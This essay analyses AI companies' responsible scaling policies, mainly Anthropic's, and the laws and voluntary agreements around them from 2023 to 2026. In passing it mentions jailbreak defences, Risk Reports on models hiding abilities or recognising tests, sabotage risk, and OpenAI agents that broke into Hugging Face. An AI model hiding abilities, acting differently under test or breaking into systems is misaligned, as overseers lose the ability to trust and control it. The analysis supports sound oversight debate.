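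The first large international agreement was voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risk below the thresholds. This was an if-then commitment to halt, but each company chose its own thresholds, and no one could punish a company for ignoring the commitment.

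Wiener's next bill, SB 1047, would have given the state that power. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. From 2026, they would also have needed yearly outside audits. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

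Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and might create a false sense of security about smaller ones. His argument did not rely on the companies' voluntary policies, so the veto is weak evidence that RSPs block regulation, though RSPs may have influenced the debate in ways that his veto message does not show.

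A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not specify which protections are adequate or when a developer must stop. If a company's framework includes a promise to stop, the company must keep it, but can remove the promise if it publishes the change and explains why.

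New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final law keeps the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents but drops the prohibition.

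The European Union went further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, protect their models and proceed only if they judge that the risk meets those criteria. Each company chooses its own criteria, as in an RSP, but it must explain its reasoning to a regulator that has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

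The American government returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern oversight and do not set a condition for halting development.

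| Measure | Published policy | Specific mitigations | Halt | Position of the main developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Yes | Each company chooses | Yes, at a threshold the company sets | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Yes, with redactions | Shutdown ability and security; the rest left largely to the company | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then gave guarded support |
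| EU code of practice, 2025 (voluntary, under a binding law) | A summary where needed; the full version goes to the regulator | Safety and security measures, with room for choice | Yes, if the company judges the risk unacceptable | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed; Meta refused |
| California's SB 53, 2025 (law) | Yes | No | Only if the company's own framework includes one | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI sought alternative ways to comply |
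| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 (law) | Yes | No | Removed before the final version | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the amended law |
| White House accord, 2026 (voluntary) | Not among the announced deadlines | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Not among the announced deadlines | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to the deadlines |

### How the companies lobbied

If companies adopted safety policies to avoid regulation, one would expect them to resist laws that made the same promises enforceable. Several did, including Google and OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 even though it required written protocols much like those they already had. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced AI, and that a state law might drive talent and companies out of California. The bill also created new legal liability, so opposing it did not prove that a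 company's own commitments were insincere.

OpenAI gave critics stronger evidence in March 2025, when it explicitly offered voluntary cooperation as part of an alternative to binding rules. In its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it asked for a voluntary partnership between the federal government and companies, and for relief from state AI laws. In August 2025, it also asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

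People in the industry also spent money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against congressional candidate Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Anthropic took the other side and gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

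Anthropic's earlier record was mixed. In July 2024, it asked California's lawmakers to remove the state's power to enforce SB 1047 before any harm occurred, and to rely mainly on holding companies liable afterwards. After lawmakers made some of the changes it wanted, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He pointed out that some developers still had no safety policy, and that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about the one it had. He was using voluntary policies to argue for a law, as Christiano had hoped companies would.

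Anthropic says that it cannot safely slow down alone because less careful competitors would overtake it. If so, the obvious answer is regulation that binds every developer, and Williams and Freund (2026) argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has done less to get it than its own reasoning calls for. They acknowledge that the political environment makes this difficult.

The companies' positions suggest that developers are fairly comfortable with duties to publish and report, but less comfortable with letting a state forbid a release or punish inadequate protections. The claim about motive fits OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 better than it fits Anthropic's support for SB 53. But lobbying in 2024 and 2025 cannot show why either company adopted its policy in 2023. Their views may have changed since then, and a company may want both a real safety programme and as little outside control as possible.

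### Whether company policies became a minimum or a maximum

By March 2026, 11 other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework. Williams and Freund write that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This is good evidence that voluntary policies helped prepare some regulation. A legislature could require every large developer to do what several already did, and opponents would find it hard to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

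The American laws require a company to have a framework like an RSP but let the company decide how demanding it should be. A developer can therefore comply with a weak framework, or weaken a strict one. In 2023 Karnofsky had hoped that strong political support would make company policies a minimum for the law. Instead, the American laws set a minimum below what the more cautious companies had already promised.

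Anthropic keeps its voluntary commitments and its legal obligations in separate documents. Williams and Freund note that it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so the commitments in its RSP do not automatically become enforceable under those laws. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, neither state's law required it to keep one.

Karnofsky wrote that month that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious mitigations or a pause under certain conditions. This is true of American law but too strong for Europe, where the code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk is a kind of conditional pause. The rule is weak because the developer sets the criteria, but a regulator can ask why a company considers a risk acceptable, which no regulator could do under the original RSPs.

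Both sides can cite his experience that policymakers find it much easier to require safety practices that companies already follow, because they care enormously about whether a practice is feasible without unduly slowing the industry. He therefore hoped that developers would adopt more protections that did not slow them down, and that laws would gradually make these compulsory.

If he is right, voluntary policies can raise the legal minimum for testing, reporting and security. They will do much less to bring about a compulsory pause, because no leading developer is likely to pause alone and show that it is practical. Laws modeled on industry practice would also have its limits, which is close to what the critics feared. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by keeping industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's RSP, including ones the company would not follow alone. Lawmakers could use these recommendations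 if political support grew, but they would have to impose something no company had tried.

### The timetable of 2024

In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched how voluntary commitments might turn into regulation. Over the next one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish if-then commitments, and companies would learn which tests and protections worked. Formal standards and outside audits would start to matter more after that. Once practices were mature enough for formal standards, perhaps in about two years, policymakers could base regulation on them. He thought it was too early for governments to require particular if-then commitments, but suggested that they encourage companies to write their own.

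The first step went roughly as he had hoped. Three leading developers had detailed frameworks when he wrote, and the total reached 12 by March 2026. Laws came sooner than the timetable suggested. The European code appeared after ten months and SB 53 after a year, before companies had settled on standard practices.

Outside checking developed more slowly. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to an independent review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, and said that no well-established organisations existed to do it more broadly. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create such organisations by promising to work with them. The White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls more than two years after Karnofsky's paper, and the first minimum standards for internal controls are due after that.

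The early laws are so general partly because legislators could not easily write detailed rules while experts still disagreed about which tests and protections were good enough. But a law can also create the expertise needed to apply it. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, giving companies a reason to pay auditors and auditors a reason to develop methods. By waiting for voluntary practice to mature, governments may have slowed its development.

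### What would have happened without RSPs

No similar country went through the same years without RSPs, so nobody can measure how they affected regulation. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and his administration then opposed many state AI laws. This political change alone could explain the lack of a federal law. The comparison with Europe does not settle the question either, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, long before the first RSP, and Europe had a stronger tradition of regulating technology.

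Karnofsky later observed that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak. Leading scientists had recently begun to warn about catastrophic risks from AI, and Britain and the United States were preparing new measures. He meant that supporters had reason to expect stricter laws. A critic could reply that a moderate alternative does the most damage at such a moment, because governments might otherwise have chosen something stronger.

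The record fits both accounts because both predict laws that resemble company policies. Suppose a government had a 40% chance of passing a disclosure law like SB 53 without RSPs and a 10% chance of passing one that could force a halt, and that RSPs changed these chances to 80% and 5%. A disclosure law would then be the most likely outcome, and supporters could fairly say that RSPs had made it more likely. But RSPs would also have halved the chance of the stricter law, and no one could tell this from the outcome.

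With these numbers, RSPs add 40 percentage points to the chance of a disclosure law and take 5 points from the chance of a law that could force a halt. They reduce overall risk unless the stricter law would reduce risk at least eight times as much as the disclosure law (40 ÷ 5). Someone who thinks public scrutiny makes companies much safer will probably accept that exchange, but someone who thinks a disclosure law would only document a dangerous race may reject even a small drop in the chance of a halt.

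## What happened when the commitments became costly to keep

When Anthropic first reached one of its thresholds, in May 2025, it had the required protections ready and did not need to stop. The next thresholds were much more demanding. By February 2026, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, and Karnofsky didn't see how Anthropic could meet the requirements in that time without a long halt. On 24 February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met a revised version of one of those thresholds.

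### The versions that promised a pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning and the next level's protections were not ready. It would then check whether it had set the test too cautiously. If the danger was real, it would not resume until the protections were in place. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

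Version 1.0 of the policy had one exception. Anthropic said it might loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible. The exception was narrower than METR's draft escape clause, which could also apply to reckless scaling by an ordinary company.

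After a year, Anthropic reported several failures to follow its policy exactly. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed around the promised sixfold safety buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, extended the interval between routine tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. If a model showed an early ability to replicate autonomously, Anthropic would now run more tests and prepare faster, but would no longer strengthen protections automatically.

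A footnote in version 2.0, which Williams and Freund compared with the original, also broadened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Any strong competitor could trigger this clause, so all the commitments were now conditional in principle. But Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections.

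Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it dropped its rule that it must define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one, because dangerous capabilities did not emerge in distinct groups. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a state. It reasoned that amateurs seeking weapons advice were more likely to get it by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one. That is plausible, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month, so it had relaxed the standard shortly before having to meet it.

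### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For each dangerous capability, a table lists the company's own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for every leading developer. Anthropic promised to promote these recommendations but did not promise to follow them alone.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
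|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its protections fall behind | Anthropic will not train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections | Anthropic promises delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Competitors with weak protections | An exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rogue state | Anthropic may lower its own protections if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic makes no promise to stop |
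| Security against states | At ASL-3, theft must cost a state significant expense | From version 2.2, ASL-3 excludes insiders working for a state; later levels imply protection against state-backed theft | Strong protection against states is a recommendation for the industry; Anthropic promises research towards it |

Anthropic still promises delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match their protections, and will delay until it can.

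Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak protections, which is the situation Anthropic fears. Even in the other two cases, the company needs good evidence about what its competitors are doing in secret. Karnofsky wrote that these promises mainly signalled Anthropic's intentions, and he expected both their benefits and their drawbacks to be fairly small.

In 2023, Anthropic refused to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's, but under version 3.0 of its policy it may argue that its own models add little to a risk that others already create. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. When the risk across the industry is high, the company must also describe its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to bring about regulation.

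This keeps part of METR's escape clause. Anthropic must still acknowledge significant risks from its own models, but it no longer has to exhaust the alternatives before it goes ahead.

One of the two kinds of document that replaced the pause commitment is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company does not treat as binding. The first goals included finding unconventional ways to secure model weights, keeping central records of AI development that AI could search for signs of sabotage, and proposing regulations that tighten as risk increases.

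Anthropic has met some of these goals. It had launched the security projects by April. Another goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the method with bounties that ran from April to September. In February, Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident that it would succeed. This is modest evidence that non-binding goals can produce real work, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. Launching a security project is also much easier than securing model weights against a state.

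The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports cover some internal models as well as public ones, and explain why the company thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic broke its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, the first being that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also listed ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes, and included Claude's review of the argument.

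Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and in the current text it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Another April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. In July the company stopped promising unredacted reports to all employees with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees must now receive them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. This weakens one check on the company, because employees who can read the whole report are well placed to notice a misleading omission.

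### How the old policy worked inside the company

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for version 3.0. He began pushing for it in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. He wrote that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the design, and that the change was not a response to high risk from current models or to a sudden loss of hope for regulation.

Karnofsky judged the old policy largely by whether it worked as a forcing function, a public goal that makes a company work urgently on protections. Its best result was better defence against jailbreaks. Researchers prioritised classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy demanded robust protection. Other teams then had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and get partner companies to use the classifiers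 too. He thought a public goal backed by the company's leaders made this cooperation possible, and that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without it.

Karnofsky's account is credible because he worked on the effort, but he is also judging his own project. The cooperation had a serious gap, since Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without the filters against biological weapons for almost a year. Karnofsky was also unsure whether blocking these particular misuses deserved so much of the company's energy.

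The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out files as large as model weights. But Karnofsky worried that this emphasis drew effort away from many small, ordinary improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought the company probably met without the new limits.

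The higher levels did not produce the same focus. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope it would not need the full protections soon. He felt pressure to find that models were still below the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have forced a halt or a drastic slowdown.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. A model would cross that threshold if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic conceded that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so it did not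 use the change to avoid that work. But outsiders could no longer hold the company to the threshold just as its models were approaching it.

Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He said he would run five kilometres faster if he were trying for a personal record than for a world record. The comparison is useful for motivating staff, but how much protection a dangerous model needs depends on the model and its potential attackers, not on what the company can achieve.

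The underlying disagreement is about how protections reduce risk. Karnofsky thinks each improvement helps somewhat, even if the total falls short, and he wanted the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of harm to the business. Someone who expects a disaster unless protections improve dramatically will see little value in an achievable goal that still leaves the company far short of what is needed.

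### Why he opposes a halt by one company

Karnofsky feared that people would dismiss a lone pause as a false alarm. He also rejected the comparison between the AI race and a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather stop together than race, but each is tempted to continue if the other stops. Enforceable promises could get both sides to stop in such a dilemma. But Karnofsky thought that some companies, which he did not name, were not far behind the leaders and would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so a promise to pause would not bring them to an agreement.

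He also argued that the leading company is the most believable advocate of regulation, because it cannot be accused of merely wanting to hold back its competitors. It would lose that advantage if it stopped and fell behind. Anthropic added in version 3.0 that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research, while developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

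These arguments are strongest against a long pause by a company with close competitors, and weaker against a short delay by one with a comfortable lead. Version 3.0 makes an exception for a clear lead. The arguments also depend on Anthropic's belief that the world is safer with it among the leading AI developers. Someone who thinks Anthropic's presence speeds up the race would see less harm in its stopping.

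Karnofsky thought a lone pause might sometimes be the best way to raise the alarm, and he had a private document on the circumstances that would call for one. But he had very low confidence that anyone could define those circumstances well enough to make a commitment. This is a large retreat from the idea behind if-then commitments, which were meant to settle the conditions for stopping before commercial pressure could influence the decision.

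Anthropic could have kept the old policy and used its escape clause when necessary. Karnofsky feared that if it did, nobody would be alarmed and other companies would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought a change made early and on principle would send a better message than one made at the last possible moment. His critics could reply that other companies might learn the same lesson from the early change.

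### Whether a pause was ever the goal

In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs, and that getting responsible companies to slow down alone had never been part of his model. He listed three aims from 2023: to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

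His earlier writing supports much of this. In *We're Not Ready*, he called for regulation in addition to RSPs and worried about pauses that only cautious developers would observe. His 2024 Carnegie paper included an escape clause that let a developer drop its commitments if a company without them was close to building a more capable model. METR's original post also allowed for competition and presented RSPs as a step towards binding rules. None of these texts predicted that companies alone would bring about a long, industry-wide halt.

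The early proposals gave pausing a larger role than Karnofsky's 2026 summary suggests. METR wanted developers to be ready to pause, and thought the most dangerous models might call for an indefinite halt. Developers were to stop by default, and METR's escape clause let them continue only after they had tried everything else, including an intensive campaign for regulation. In his 2024 example, Karnofsky also concluded that a developer without the required protections would probably have to pause. Governments could also hardly learn how to enforce a conditional pause from policies under which no company would ever stop.

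The two accounts are compatible if the possibility of a pause was a means to Karnofsky's other aims. A company that expects to halt unless it improves its security has a strong reason to improve it. He partly accepted this when he wrote that embarrassment and poor performance reviews would be a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training. He was relatively optimistic that more specific and realistic goals would make up the difference.

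Karnofsky's summary is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 policy than with his own writing. The company made a firm promise with an exception for emergencies, and nothing in the policy suggested that ordinary competition would be a reason to continue. Karnofsky acknowledged that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this. He wished the first version had not given that impression so strongly.

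### The critics' case

Oliver Habryka objected to what Anthropic employees had told outsiders about the policy. Private assurances are difficult to check, but Anthropic's published wording supports the complaint that people had reason to think the promise was binding. Version 1.0 used the word "commit" in its sentence about pausing, and the broader 2024 escape clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic had let a false impression stand. People may have supported the company, joined it or recommended it to others partly because they believed it would pause.

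The change also makes later promises harder to trust. Outsiders could compare the company's behaviour with a rule under version 1.0, but under version 3.0 they must rely much more on Anthropic's judgement about its competitors, the quality of its own arguments and when a pause is wise. The company can reverse any of its new commitments in the same way, although Karnofsky pointed out that this revision had taken a year of difficult work.

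In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with bold and costly stands, but thought its safety culture, though relatively strong, still fell short of what the situation requires. In his view, Anthropic looks good to people who think careful work can solve AI safety, and much less good to those who think the problem is far harder. He later complained, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserted rather than argued that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. That belief matters more now that Anthropic has no general rule requiring it to stop.

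Others thought the revision confirmed what critics had predicted in 2023. One reader of Karnofsky's essay had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to avoid responsibility for the lack of regulation. The change also fits the warning behind Control AI's 2023 campaign, that nobody outside the company could make it keep its promise.

Events supported that warning. A company under competitive pressure removed a burdensome restriction before it had to comply, and no outside body could prevent this. But there is not enough evidence to conclude that Anthropic adopted the policy to mislead people or delay regulation. A company that planned to ignore its rules could have kept the reassuring wording and used the escape clause later. Critics can fairly reply that the public bears the same risk whether the company was insincere in 2023 or changed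 its mind afterwards.

Karnofsky thought governments might at least get a more accurate message from the new policy, since Anthropic now admits that it cannot keep risks low without regulation. He recognised that officials might instead conclude that companies recommend protections they do not intend to adopt, and he considered both conclusions mostly true.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving only their own views, disliked the revision at first and became more positive as they studied it. But they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, while a Risk Report that admits high risk and then justifies a release would probably provoke less reaction.

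They were less troubled by this than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause already allowed it not to. In their view, the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

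That reasoning is persuasive only if a pause was unlikely anyway. Suppose the chance of a pause when one was needed was 20% under the old promise and is 10% under the new policy. That drop could matter more than better reports. If the old chance was only 2%, the new policy could reduce it by at most 2 percentage points.

Williams and Freund welcomed the reports on internal models, the specific goals in the Roadmap and the promise to try to match a competitor's better protections where the cost is similar. They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections. But the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested easy commitments that Anthropic could have made unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of capability. Their largest concern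 about other companies was that those companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers had already made allowances for competition. OpenAI says in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it will halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate protections. But it may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Its protections must also remain stronger than the competitor's.

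OpenAI's default is to halt, but it accepts competition as a reason for an exception, as Anthropic did in version 2.0. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is closer to Anthropic's version 3.0. In it, Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it might adopt them only if other developers did too. Anthropic's change a year later made its policy more like this major competitor's, but also added more detailed public reporting.

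OpenAI's best-known halt was a response to an accident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The first serious test of the new policy concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 set a threshold at two years of ordinary progress in one year, the same definition Anthropic had used for the higher of its old research thresholds. In the July revision's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a total gain of 3 × 3, or ninefold. Two ordinary years produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a company would have to achieve about that much in one year to reach the threshold.

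Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of progress to double. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the effort may produce less than twice the progress. The doubling must also plausibly come from automation and seem likely to lead to further acceleration. If AI merely compensates for a slowdown in other kinds of progress, Anthropic does not count the threshold as met. The company would also meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

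In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for accelerated research, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met that threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

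Karnofsky had predicted that honest risk assessment would be easier without the threat of a forced halt. Anthropic's announcement fits this prediction, since the company declared the threshold met before any released model had clearly met it. The announcement does not prove him right, because other pressures could also explain it. METR was examining the same question with access to confidential information, and a company preparing to sell shares has to disclose important risks to investors.

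Outside scrutiny had improved, but the public still saw little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely state their main conclusions about risk, and they broadly agreed with Anthropic about its level. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster, so most readers cannot check the basis for that agreement. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

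On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its security first (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In October, Amodei had said that the company held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

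These are real delays by a leading developer, and they came after Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause. Amodei presented the company's November measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he was proposing. Anthropic also planned to release a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Supporters of version 3.0 can argue that a company with good intentions can slow down without a rigid rule.

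The old policy would probably have demanded much more, including securing model weights against state-backed attackers. Its threshold applied to a model's actual abilities, so a forecast alone might not have triggered it before the next model existed. Anthropic could also have tried to use its escape clause. But if the promise had still been in place and the next model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to either halt for a very long time or publicly admit that it was setting the promise aside. It now has a delay of at least six weeks and can decide the length itself.
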